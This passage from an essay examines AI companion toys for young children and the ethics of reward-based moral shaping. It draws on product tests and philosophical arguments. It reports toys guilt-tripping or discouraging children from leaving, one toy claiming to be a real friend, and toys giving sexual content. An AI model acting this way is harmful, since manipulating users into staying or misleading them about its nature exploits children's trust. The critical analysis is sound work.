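Sharing is undesirable under this policy because two children drawing together talk to each other instead of the bear. Complaints about the brother are worth twice as much. Even if the company keeps its instruction to praise sharing, the girl may still get more of the bear's attention for criticizing her brother than for giving him a turn. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, because the instruction covers only one kind of reply and the tuning determines the rest.

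Outsiders can see how a toy replies, but not what the company measures. The product tests published so far show which behaviour gets the sort of response that could reinforce it. They did not count how often children repeated a behaviour after the toy responded warmly to it.

### Toys that object when a child leaves

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, but could test only three because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The three were Miko 3, the teddy bear Kumma, and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. Adult researchers talked to the toys, then said they had to go or wanted to play with friends.

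When researchers said they wanted to leave, Kumma let them go and reminded them that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Grok sometimes wished them a great time, but once answered "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together. Miko 3 did the most to discourage them from leaving. When one researcher asked to go, the robot made a scared face, covered it with its hands, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. When another asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would be very sad.

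Murray and colleagues note that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times. The researchers report examples but not how often each response occurred, so it is unclear whether a child would hear an objection at every goodbye or at one in twenty.

In one example from Murray and colleagues, a researcher told Miko 3 "I want to play with my friends", and it started a music video of a nursery rhyme. They say it is unclear whether the company meant this to draw children back in. The robot may have processed the word "play" as a request for a song. In Common Sense Media's tests, when a tester described sitting down next to the same model, it responded with a fact about a song called "Sit Next to Me". Whatever the cause, starting a video could keep a child with the robot when she was about to go and find her friends.

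The best evidence on whether objecting to a goodbye keeps users talking comes from adults who use companion apps. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular apps answered at least a third of users' farewells with guilt, neediness or a hint of something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after their goodbye for up to 14 times as long as neutral replies did. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

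Nobody has repeated these experiments with five-year-olds, who may well be more susceptible. If a robot looks frightened when a child leaves and cheers up when she stays, her relief reinforces staying. The tactic works best on a considerate child, because one who doesn't care how the robot feels can walk off. It also wrongly teaches the considerate child that a good friend doesn't leave.

### Prizes for coming back

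Miko 3 also gives children a daily bonus of "gems", which they can exchange for digital stickers. The screen shows the stickers they haven't unlocked, greyed out, with the number of gems each one requires. A child earns the bonus by using the robot that day, and she gets the same number of gems whether or not she has been kind to her brother.

Murray and colleagues report that after each exchange the robot displays four suggestions for what to do next, and that the fourth sometimes opens content that requires a $14.99-a-month subscription. Children without a subscription see this suggestion too, so the company profits when they pester a parent into buying one.

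Common Sense Media's staff tested Miko 3, Curio's plush alien Grem and the stuffed dinosaur Bondu through set questions and free play, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. When a tester with a six-year-old's account ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. When a tester worried aloud about using Bondu too much, it insisted that, as a friend, it was real. Miko 3 agreed to talk all night.

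All this conflicts with what many parents want. In the survey that accompanied the tests, 56% said they did not want an AI toy to serve as a companion.

### How toys answer affection and sadness

In several of these tests, the toys responded warmly when testers confided in them. A tester told Grem that she felt she could trust it with her thoughts, and it promised to be there for her at any time. Another told Miko 3 that she loved it and looked forward to their chats. It replied that the chats made it happy too.

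Curio's Gabbo responded very differently to affection in a University of Cambridge study of children up to the age of five. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, children hugged and kissed Gabbo. When one five-year-old said "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The researchers filmed 14 children playing with the toy at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent while the child drew. They also surveyed early-years staff and ran discussion groups with staff and 19 leaders of children's charities.

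In the terms of the bear's table, that child showed affection and got coldness. A filter meant for sexual or romantic talk probably caught an innocent remark. It is unlikely that anyone at Curio decided children should stop saying "I love you". Jenny Gibson, who co-led the study, told Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) that the response was perhaps overcompensation. She doesn't think a toy should tell a child that it loves them back. It could say that the remark was sweet, that it is only a toy and doesn't have feelings like the child's, and that the child can give it a hug.

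When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", it misheard him as saying "you're sad", told him not to worry because it was a happy little bot, and changed the subject. The researchers fear that a child treated this way may conclude that his sadness doesn't matter. They also fear that a child who tells the toy instead of an adult will get no comfort from an adult. When another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, the toy said it couldn't open the present.

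Gabbo and Grem come from the same company and share the same core conversational software, yet Gabbo responded to affection with a warning, while Grem made a promise when a user expressed trust. The two research teams tested the toys at different times and one used adult testers, so a software update or the exact wording could explain the contrast. Still, it is some evidence that these companies don't have a consistent policy on affection. A few filmed sessions can't show how often either response occurs, but a child who gets a promise one day and a warning the next can't learn much about friendship from those responses.

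### What politeness got eight children

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* describes a University of Washington study of older children playing with the same company's toys. Eight children aged 6 to 11 took part in two sessions in October 2025. They played freely with Grok, Grem and Gabbo in groups of two or three, with adults beside them. The researchers analysed 262 minutes of video and the toys' logs of what everybody said.

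At first the children treated the toys much like new classmates. They asked about names, birthdays and favourite colours, and began their questions with "please" or "Can I ask you something?" One girl hugged a toy after it told the group that its favourite number was seven.

The toys then stopped responding as the children wanted. The adults had explained that "go to sleep" would switch a toy off, but one boy, whom the researchers call Elias, said "go to bed", and the toy kept suggesting things to do. He later complained that it hadn't listened to him "like 26 million times". When another toy played a song that a boy called Joon disliked, he politely asked for a different one. That didn't work, so he said "stop", and then "go to sleep".

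A girl called Nina asked Grem for a story and got either silence or "What would you like to do today?" She shook it, asked whether it was awake and tried again. Later, when she wanted a song, she banged a toy on the head and ordered it to wake up, and it eventually played one.

These details matter more for children's manners than anything in the toys' scripts. Polite requests went unanswered, and behaviour that goes unrewarded tends to fade. At least once, a toy responded after being shaken and banged. It probably responded because its software had caught up, not because of the blow, but a child can't tell the difference, and occasional rewards keep a behaviour going.

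Elias and his partner found that they could not interrupt Grok. They had more success when they waited for it to offer something funny and asked for a joke, which it told. The toy rewarded them for following its lead. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) holds that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy. By that standard, the proportions were reversed in the two boys' play.

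The children turned against the toys. They cheered when one couldn't answer an impossible sum, called the toys "ugly" and "evil", and joked about throwing them in the ocean, according to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026). The researchers link this to the constant breakdowns. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group using a toy that worked properly, and children also enjoy provoking a machine in front of their friends. All eight children belonged to a group that regularly helps adults design technology, so they may have been more inclined than most to look for faults.

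If frustration was the cause, a rule against insults would be unfair in these conditions. The invented bear would have gone silent on children its own failures had provoked, and they would have taken its silence for another failure. Faced with unexplained silences, Nina concluded that "this thing does not work" rather than wondering what she had done wrong.

### Makers' replies and reported benefits

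Toy maker Miko told the Associated Press (AP) in November 2025 that it encourages children to spend time with friends and family and did not build its robot to be their only attachment. Curio, another toy maker, told the AP that it had designed its safeguards carefully and that parents could monitor conversations. OpenAI, whose models power some of the toys, referred Murray and colleagues to rules that require its business customers to keep minors safe.

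Some companies have changed their products under pressure. In 2025 Kumma gave PIRG's testers explicit sexual advice, and its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales for a time. When PIRG tested the bear again in 2026, it cut off unsuitable conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice. PIRG also got sexually explicit answers in 2025 from a talking bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three. In December 2025 Alilo said it was conducting a rigorous review, but the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026.

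In November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of these toys and would screen new ones strictly.

FoloToy's Kumma bear shows that a company can change how a toy responds within a year, but FoloToy was fixing what the bear would talk about. A filter can look for sexual words or instructions for lighting a match, but "I'll miss you" contains no words it would block. Testers would have to score how toys respond to goodbyes separately, and count how often a toy lets a child leave at the first attempt.

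Common Sense Media's testers found some merits in the toys, which could prompt children to ask questions, make up stories around a child's name and interests, and handle simple requests such as telling a joke. The toys often answered openly prejudiced remarks with "That's not true" or "Let's be kind to everyone". These replies are about the closest thing to a moral script in any of the published tests. But a toy that gives them can still reward a child with gems for logging on.

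Most of the parents and teachers in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. That chatbot was a teaching program with a clear goal, not a general chatbot inside a plush animal. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found little or no evidence about how these toys affect young children's education or development, for good or bad.

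### When Moxie's company ran out of money

A toy can also stop rewarding a child altogether. Moxie was a robot with an animated face that the Californian company Embodied sold for about $800 to families with children aged five to ten. Its stated aim was similar to the bear's, and it led children through activities about kindness, friendship, respect and similar themes. Some parents of autistic children bought it to give them practice in conversation.

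In December 2024 Embodied announced that an investor had pulled out and the company was closing. Its robot, Moxie, needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so it would soon stop talking. Embodied said it could not refund most owners, and it supplied a letter to help parents tell their children. Parents posted videos of children crying. Later that month the company offered free software, OpenMoxie, that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home.

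Those videos can't show how most children reacted, since parents had little reason to film children who didn't mind. But an ordinary business failure meant that every habit a child kept up for Moxie's praise lost its reward on the same day. A child who had learned that a robot goes quiet when she misbehaves could easily have concluded, wrongly, that her misbehavior had silenced hers for good.

Smaller versions of this happen whenever a family reaches the monthly limit on free use or lets a subscription lapse. As with a lost connection, the toy could at least say why it has stopped.

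### How a good detector punishes innocent speech

A toy bear that goes silent after insults must first detect them. Suppose a girl makes 1,000 remarks to it, and 20 are insults. If the bear detects 90% of the insults, it goes silent 18 times. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 remarks, it goes silent another 49 times. So 49 of its 67 silences, or 73%, would follow innocent remarks.

In general, if *p* is the share of remarks that are unkind, *h* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent remarks that it wrongly flags, then

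share of silences she deserves = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on the child. With the same detector:

| Unkind remarks in 1,000 | Silences she deserves | Silences she doesn't deserve | Undeserved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |

The rudest child is the most likely to deserve the toy's silences. The politest child rarely insults the toy but makes many innocent remarks that the detector can mistake for insults. The company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8% before even half of the silences she receives were deserved.

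None of this would be obvious from the company's figures. The detector judges 949 of every 1,000 remarks correctly, so an advertisement could truthfully call it 95% accurate, even though a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

The assumption that the detector catches 90% of insults is probably generous, too. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 test of moderation systems on conversations between young people and generative AI, in which the best system missed about one risky interaction in three. Risky conversations differ from a five-year-old's insults, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the bear's detector missed the same share, it would catch 13 of the girl's 20 insults, and with the same false alarms 79% of her silences would be undeserved. The review also found, across 100 studies, that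 researchers had tested few safeguards and had often measured technical performance rather than whether children came to less harm.

### What inconsistent penalties teach

The silences look accurate when measured by contingency (ΔP), which is 0.85 because a silence follows 90% of unkind remarks and 5% of innocent ones. A researcher could work out the rule from a transcript, but the girl doesn't have one. If she makes 200 remarks a day, she meets about ten undeserved silences and fewer than four deserved ones.

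If the false alarms came at random, she would probably decide, as Nina did, that the toy is broken. That conclusion would be fairly harmless, but it would also make the deserved silences useless.

Real detectors don't err at random, however, because they are more likely to flag remarks that contain a rude word. They will tend to flag a girl who is quoting the villain in a story, joking with her brother, or reporting what a boy at school called her. She may then learn from experience that the bear goes away when she talks about being hurt. A child who learned that would tell the bear about fewer of her troubles, and the company's records would show fewer flagged remarks, as if her manners had improved.

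Missed insults could also make the girl harder to discourage when her parents try to stop her. In 1970, Jan Deur and Ross Parke gave boys marbles for punching a padded doll. For some of the boys, an unpleasant buzzer replaced the marble on half of the punches. Later the marbles stopped, and for some boys the buzzer then followed every punch. Boys who had previously heard the buzzer on half of their punches kept punching longer than those who had earned a marble every time. The girl's situation is similar if her insults make her little brother laugh and only sometimes silence the bear.

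## Whether shaping a child by reward wrongs the child

Suppose a company fixed a bear that goes silent after innocent remarks, so that it praised only real kindness and paused only after real blows, and the girl became more generous. The company might still be wronging her. To wrong someone is to violate a claim she has against you, which can happen without harming her, as when a friend reads her diary and never tells anyone. Three arguments suggest that the company would be wronging the girl: that it manipulates her, that it makes choices that should be hers later, and that it deceives her.

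### The argument from manipulation

1. The bear's rewards get the girl to share without her grasping why sharing is good.
2. Influence that bypasses a person's reasons is manipulation.
3. Manipulating a person wrongs her.
4. So the company wrongs the girl.

Premise 1 is true of only some bears. A bear that says "Your brother has been waiting for the red one" gives the child a reason to share, if that is true. The stories give her no such reason, since three minutes of story would work just as well to reward her for hiding her brother's shoes.

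But a girl who shares to get a story is still reasoning, because she has worked out what earns stories and acts on it, much as an adult takes a job for the pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is a problem for premise 2. If "bypassing reason" means influencing people without their deliberating at all, as many imagine subliminal advertising does, then even a guilt trip isn't manipulation. If it covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation too.

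Massimo Renzo's account, also described in the encyclopedia, fits the bear's case better. Renzo thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The girl's brother wants to draw, which is a good reason to give him a turn. If the stories make her lose sight of that, she does the right thing for a worse reason than she would have had without the bear. The finding that children shared less after their gifts stopped suggests that this can happen. But if a child had no intention of sharing, the stories can't have replaced a better reason for doing so.

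A toy company presumably doesn't intend any of this, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk argues that carelessness is enough. On this view, people manipulate when they choose a way to influence someone without caring whether it reveals any reasons to that person. A company that keeps whichever replies produce the longest sessions fits that description, even if nobody there planned to make a child feel guilty. The description doesn't fit a company that has its bear praise sharing and checks whether children understand why sharing matters.

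The bear's silences raise a different worry, because some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. One of the encyclopedia's examples is emotional blackmail, such as threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship. A bear that turns cold until the girl apologises does much the same thing. A short pause that ends after a set time puts far less pressure on her.

On premise 3, few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, the manipulation may count against his action, but her safety can outweigh it. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is right, anyone who accuses the toy company has to say which of the girl's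 rights it infringes.

### Parents do it too

Parents and teachers also praise children for sharing before the children understand why it matters, and a toddler can't yet weigh reasons. The British philosopher R. S. Peters called this problem the paradox of moral education in *Reason and Habit* (1974). He wrote that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". In *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, Harðarson (2021) describes the paradox as a puzzle about how training by other people can produce someone who thinks for herself, rather than as a contradiction. If influencing a child before she can weigh reasons always wronged her, nobody could bring up a child without wronging her.

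Harðarson finds an answer in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke thought that freedom depends on being able to hold back a desire long enough to examine it, and that this takes practice. A child who cares about praise and shame has a motive to stop before she grabs the crayon, which gives her time to think. Locke compared this concern for reputation to a rootstock, onto which parents can later graft true moral principles. He also wanted adults to reason with children from the time they can talk.

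However, Locke opposed rewarding children with treats. He argued that a father who gives his son apples or sugar plums for learning his lessons only encourages the boy's love of pleasure. By that standard, the bear may reward a child with praise but not with stories.

In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani argues that the paradox is only apparent, because forming habits need not conflict with learning to reflect. Much then depends on which habit the child forms. Looking at her brother before she takes a crayon will often give the girl something worth thinking about, which listening for the bear's approval won't do.

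None of this shows that a company may do whatever parents do. The encyclopedia describes a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, and uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this. Similarly, children can't grow up without influences that bypass their reasons, but it doesn't follow that anyone may use such influences on them for any purpose.

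Inon (2022), in *Benign Manipulation in Education*, gives an example that helps show what is different about parents. One couple used to drive the long way home from the grandparents' house so that their son would fall asleep. At two and a half, he asked why getting there was so quick and getting back took so long. Inon considers this unobjectionable manipulation. The parents knew what their son needed, they were there when he challenged them, and they could explain what they had done.

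Inon judges well-meant manipulation of children by its consequences, by how it affects both sides' understanding, and by whether it breaches trust. Inon rejects the simpler defence that manipulation can't violate a child's autonomy because she has none yet. Young children govern themselves in some matters, and adults often act without reflecting, as when they pick chips at lunch. Children also learn to take responsibility partly because adults treat them as responsible a little early.

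Good parents can therefore defend rewarding a child because they answer for what they do, explain it, and phase out the rewards as the child comes to understand why the behavior matters.

### Whether a machine could meet the same conditions

A toy bear built on a language model can explain sharing as often as a girl asks. But if a separate rule in the software stops the bear's story, the model may have no information about that rule and may give a plausible but false reason for stopping. The company could prevent this by attaching a fixed explanation to each rule.

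Fading the rewards is also easy to program. Suppose the bear tells a story on 90% of the days when the girl shares and 10% of the days when she doesn't. Sharing then raises the probability of a story by 0.8, a difference called ΔP. The company could reduce ΔP to zero by cutting the stories on sharing days to 10% or by raising the stories on other days to 90%. With the second method, the girl loses nothing and has no reason to think the bear has become stingy. Knowing when to begin is harder. A parent may notice her handing over a crayon when she thinks nobody is looking, but a bear that picks up only what she says will miss it.

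A machine can't take responsibility for what it does. A toy bear can produce an apology, but nobody can usefully blame it or make it compensate anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot does only what people have programmed or trained it to do, so its developers and sellers share responsibility for harm they should have foreseen. That may help a court, but a five-year-old who thinks the bear's silence was unfair needs somebody who will listen and can change the rule that day.

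A parent could justify a toy bear's rewards to a child if the company let parents read the rules for those rewards and switch them off. The bear would then resemble a star chart on the fridge. Neither the bear nor the chart can explain why it rewards the child, but a parent put up the chart and can take it down.

### The child's right to an open future

1. A child has a right that nobody settle in advance the choices that will be hers to make as an adult.
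2. A bear that shapes what she values settles some of those choices.
3. So the company violates her right.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the child's right to an open future in 1980. He thought that children hold some adult rights in trust, and that other people can violate these rights before the child is able to use them. For example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates the baby's future right to walk down the street. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) recounts Feinberg's test case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of ordinary school after the eighth grade. Feinberg wanted education to leave a child with as many opportunities as possible.

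Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that every upbringing closes some options. A child raised on an Amish farm will probably never become a surgeon, and growing up in a city flat rules out an Amish childhood. Mills also doubted that sampling a little of everything is better for a child than becoming deeply involved in one way of life.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum adds two cases. In one, a father refuses to have his baby daughter baptised into a sect that accepts only people baptised as infants. In the other, a mother takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons. Each parent closes an option for good or makes it much harder to take up, but neither seems to violate the child's rights.

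A more modest version of premise 1 gives children a right to a reasonable range of options. Mianna Lotz, who replied to Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), holds that parents owe children such a range and the skills to reflect on it. Millum finds this plausible but points out that it doesn't specify which options matter. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that children's interests and their other rights can support whatever is sound in such claims.

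Premise 2 has a further problem. A bear that teaches a girl to share changes what she wants but not her options, so she can still grow up to be a miser. Adults have no general right against other people changing their preferences. In Millum's example, a friend may talk someone out of a taste for whisky by explaining the cancer risk, but may not remove it by hypnosis without consent. If shaping an adult's preferences doesn't in itself violate the adult's rights, then shaping a girl's preferences can't in itself violate the rights she will have as an adult. It matters how the company shapes them, so the question is again whether it manipulates her.

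The right does count against a toy that weakens a child's ability to choose at all, as a toy bear might if it settled every quarrel over crayons for years.

A widely used AI toy could also make children more alike. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*, an essay on the ethics of these toys, warns that they could be used to shape children's opinions. All parents limit their children's options, but they do so in different ways, so children still turn out differently. An AI bear in a million homes would push all those children the same way. John Stuart Mill feared in 1859 that state schooling would mould people to be exactly like one another, and a dominant toy company might have a similar effect. That would be a loss to society, but it doesn't show that the company wrongs any individual child, because each child gets the same praise however many others hear it.

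### Acting hurt and playing pretend

1. A bear that whimpers when the girl hits it leads her to believe that it has feelings.
2. That belief is false.
3. Giving someone a false belief in order to change her behaviour wrongs her.
4. So the company wrongs the girl.

Robert Sparrow made an early version of this argument about robot pets in 2002 and developed it with Linda Sparrow in a 2006 paper on robots for older people. They argued that people can get much comfort from a robot's affection only by deluding themselves about it, and that this violates a duty to see the world as it is. Sharkey and Sharkey object to deception only when it harms individuals or society, but they think people can be deceived without anyone intending it. For example, some people with dementia try to feed their therapy dolls or give up their own beds to them, although the makers only meant to produce a toy.

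Tom Sorell and Heather Draper use a stricter definition, under which a robot is deceptive only if its makers intend people to believe something false, such as that it is a real animal. Mark Coeckelbergh compares such machines to a magic show, in which the audience knows there is a trick and helps the performance along. Children often play along in the same way, as when a girl feeds mud cake to a doll without believing it is hungry.

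Premise 1 is therefore uncertain, though a five-year-old can know that a robot is artificial and still believe it has thoughts. Sharkey and Sharkey think the comparison with a magic show is least convincing for very young children, who may not know there is a trick.

One way to tell pretence from deception is to see who controls the game. If the girl says "pretend you're better now" and the bear cheers up, she is playing. If the bear keeps whimpering until she apologises, the company controls the game and is using it to change what she does outside the game too.

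Premise 2 is a safe assumption for the toys now on sale. Even if some AI system turned out to have feelings, a whimper triggered by a motion sensor would not be evidence of them.

Father Christmas is a good test of premise 3. Many parents tell their children that he brings presents only to those who behave, so the reward depends on a false belief. Few adults feel that their parents wronged them by this. But it happens once a year, and parents eventually tell the child the truth, after which she often helps keep the secret from a younger brother. A toy bear that acts hurt does so all year, and nobody has planned when to tell the child the truth about it.

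The bear's pretended hurt also exploits the girl's concern for anyone in pain, which is the motive parents hope to encourage. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Inon quotes, thinks lying to children is harder to justify than playing on their sympathy. The bear plays on the girl's sympathy by misleading her. When she learns at eight that nothing was hurt, she may become more suspicious of other people's tears, though this is a guess.

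### Four versions of the bear

A company could build the bear in any of these ways:

| Version | Does it give her a reason? | Does it need a false belief? | Whose purpose does it mainly serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a blow, it says "I stop when there's hitting, because hitting can break me", then pauses for 15 seconds | Yes, a modest one | No | The child's and her parents' |
| After a blow, it pauses without a word | No | No, though she may form one | The child's and her parents' |
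| After a blow, it whimpers and says that she hurt it | Yes, a false one | Yes | The parents', and perhaps the company's |
| It tells an extra story when she asks for the maker's other toys | No | No | The company's |

All three arguments favor the bear that explains and pauses, because its reason is true, it leaves the child free to disagree, and it doesn't pretend to be upset. But its reason is about damage to a toy, so an adult still has to explain why hitting her brother is worse.

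The bear that pauses silently leaves her to guess why, a fault that one sentence would mostly repair.

The bear that pretends to be hurt might reduce hitting more than either of these, and some parents would find the pretense worthwhile. Sorell and Draper, who object to deception when it serves the deceiver, might excuse a pretense meant only to stop a child from hitting. They could hardly excuse the same pretense when it keeps her from leaving. Miko 3 made a scared face when a tester said goodbye, which could have that effect on a child.

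The objection to the bear that rewards brand loyalty is that it manipulates the child. She has no good reason to want those toys more than others, and a five-year-old is unlikely to see why the company wants her to. This objection applies even though the bear could be honest and leaves her future open, since she can buy whatever she likes when she grows up. Sharkey and Sharkey report a similar warning from the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, that companies could exploit people's bonds with robots to sell them things.

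### Whether the policy would survive being explained

A policy passes a publicity test if it would still work, and people would still accept it, after somebody explained it to everyone it affects. Immanuel Kant proposed a version for politics in 1795, and Sissela Bok later applied one to lies. For the bear, the people to ask are the girl and her parents. Alan Strudler's account of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests why the test is useful. Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works.

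The bear that explains and pauses passes easily, since the explanation is part of the policy. The silent bear passes too, and explaining its policy would make it the same as the first bear. The bear that feigns hurt fails if the girl stops caring about its whimpers once she knows they are an act. If she knows and plays along anyway, the whimpering has become pretend play. The brand-loyalty bear probably fails with her parents.

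But the test can reject a good policy. In the felt-tip pen experiment, certificates put children off drawing only when the children expected them. Suppose the bear very occasionally surprises the girl with a story after a kind act. If someone explains this to her in advance, she will start to expect the story, and a harmless reward may become harmful. The company could avoid this by telling her parents beforehand and the girl afterwards.

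A bad policy can also pass this test. A father who believes that boys shouldn't cry might ask for a bear that turns cold toward his five-year-old son whenever the boy cries. The father accepts the policy, and the boy, who has heard the same thing all his life, nods when his father explains it. The bear's coldness works just as well when the boy knows about it, as nagging and peer pressure do. But the boy's agreement counts for very little, because he is afraid to contradict his father.

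### A child whom adults treat harshly

Some children don't have the good parents that AI toys are compared with. A boy whose parents shout, hit him or punish him unpredictably might be treated most fairly by an AI toy bear that tells him the rule, applies it the same way each time and then carries on in a friendly voice. He could learn that a rule can have a reason and that a quarrel can end. Locke, although he believed in using shame to discipline children, warned that "slavish Discipline makes a slavish Temper".

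The evidence for this is indirect. The psychologist Emmy Werner and colleagues followed nearly 700 children born on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1955. About a third of those who faced serious early risks, such as poverty and family conflict, grew into competent and caring adults. They had typically had a close bond with at least one steady person, often a grandparent or another relative. Unlike a toy bear, a grandparent can also feed a child, take him home for the weekend and confront his father. Sharkey and Sharkey cite evidence that Paro, a robot seal, can improve the well-being of vulnerable users, but that research is mainly about older people.

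The same boy could also be harmed the most. Sharkey and Sharkey cite research that lonely people are more inclined to see a mind in a machine, so he is more likely to take the bear for a real friend and to suffer if it starts responding coldly or its maker goes out of business. Sharkey and Sharkey also fear that relatives will visit an older person less if a robot seems to provide enough company. A teacher who sees the boy calm with his bear might likewise be slower to ask what is happening at home.

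A company that wants to help such a child should make a bear that stays friendly however he behaves, encourages him to talk to an adult he trusts, and is honest about being a toy. His parents' harshness weakens the complaint about manipulation, since without the bear he would still be shaped by rewards and punishments, and by worse ones. But it doesn't excuse the company for deceiving him, because a boy with few people to rely on especially needs to know which of his friends can come and help.

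## Who should set the reward policy

Even a friendly bear that is honest about being a toy will praise some things and ignore others, and somebody has to choose which. That choice is one of five decisions in a reward policy:

- which behaviours the bear encourages or discourages
- which means nobody may use, such as pretending to be hurt
- how long any silence lasts
- what the company tells the family about the rules
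- who can switch the rules off

These decisions call for different kinds of knowledge, so one person need not make them all. Parents know whether grace before meals matters in their home, but they are unlikely to find out for themselves how long a robot tortoise must hide before children stop hitting it. A company can test that, but it has no special insight into grace. Trials can show roughly how long a pause should last, but not what a toy bear ought to reward, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about that.

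### Standards that everyone has reason to accept

In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the British philosopher Michael Hand offers a way to sort the possible targets. He starts from the facts that people are roughly equal in strength, care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, and want more than there is to go round. Conflict is therefore always likely, and cooperation can easily break down. So everyone has reason to want shared rules against hurting, stealing, lying and cheating, along with duties to be fair, keep promises and help people in need.

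Because this argument doesn't depend on anyone's religion or politics, Hand thinks adults may train children to keep these rules, using rewards and punishments as well as reasons. Other moral standards have no conclusive justification. For those, Hand wants teachers to set out the arguments and let children decide for themselves, so a teacher shouldn't reward one answer over another.

A toy bear might reward a child for not hitting people, saying grace, or being loyal to their country. Not hitting people easily passes Hand's test. Saying grace fails because its point depends on religious claims that thoughtful people dispute. Patriotic loyalty is less clear. A country needs citizens who obey its laws and pay its taxes, but they can do both without loving it, and philosophers disagree about whether they should love it. Alasdair MacIntyre defended patriotism as a virtue in 1984, while George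 Kateb later called it a mistake. Hand, who has also written about patriotism in schools, thinks teachers should present it as an open question.

The test also gives a reason to treat the girl's insults to the bear differently from insults to her brother. The rules prevent conflicts between people, and the bear isn't a person, so meeting insults to it with silence has to be justified separately, and the case for it is weaker.

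However, a morality built only on Hand's argument is rather narrow. Animals don't take part in human cooperation, so the argument gives no direct reason to be kind to a cat, and many parents would find it very strange if a toy bear were neutral about that. Someone also has to judge which standards pass, and at a toy company that could easily be a product manager working to a deadline.

### What parents may pass on

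Parents have the best claim to choose among acceptable targets. They know the child, they are usually nearby when a rule goes wrong, and the child can complain to them. Many also want this kind of help, according to the Common Sense Media survey. But it is less clear that parents should be free to have a machine teach any value they hold.

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that parents' rights come from their relationship with their children. Children need an adult who loves them and has authority over them, and many adults find something in raising a child that no other relationship offers. Parents and children couldn't have this closeness if parents had to hide what they cared about. A father who takes his daughter to church, or reads her the stories he loved as a boy, will influence her values, and he has a right to do so because their relationship would be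 poorer otherwise. But he has no right to turn her into a copy of himself, and he must help her become able to judge his values for herself.

This gives parents less authority over a bear than it first seems to. A girl learns something about her parents when the family says grace together. If a bear rewards her with a story for saying grace alone in her bedroom, her parents have arranged for her to acquire a religious habit without sharing anything with her. They could reply that a children's Bible also teaches her when they aren't there, but the book doesn't reward her for each prayer.

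Matthew Clayton would object even to the shared grace if the parents meant it to bring her into their faith. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), he compares parents with governments. Most people don't choose their state, which can force them to obey and profoundly shapes their lives. Many liberals conclude that a government may not enrol its citizens in a religion. All of this is at least as true of a five-year-old's family. Clayton concludes that parents may raise her to treat other people justly, but may not enrol her in a contested doctrine, for example by having her baptised. If she later rejects the faith, she can complain that they made her serve an ideal she doesn't share.

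Brighouse and Swift's account suggests the objection that governments and families need different things. A citizen can deal with a tax office without knowing what its staff believe, but a mother who excluded her daughter from saying grace until the girl could consent would be keeping her at a distance from something important. Clayton can answer that people once found it just as natural for a king to choose his subjects' church.

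The table applies the three positions to the three targets. None of these philosophers wrote about talking bears, so the entries extend their arguments.

| Target | Brighouse and Swift | Clayton | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hitting people | Parents may use the bear | Parents may use the bear | Adults may reward it |
| Saying grace | Parents may say it with her, but have a weak case for leaving it to the bear | Parents may not enrol her | Adults may discuss it, but not reward it |
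| Loyalty to country | Parents may share their own attachment, with the same doubt about the bear | Parents may teach her to support just institutions, but not devotion to one nation | Adults may discuss it as an open question |

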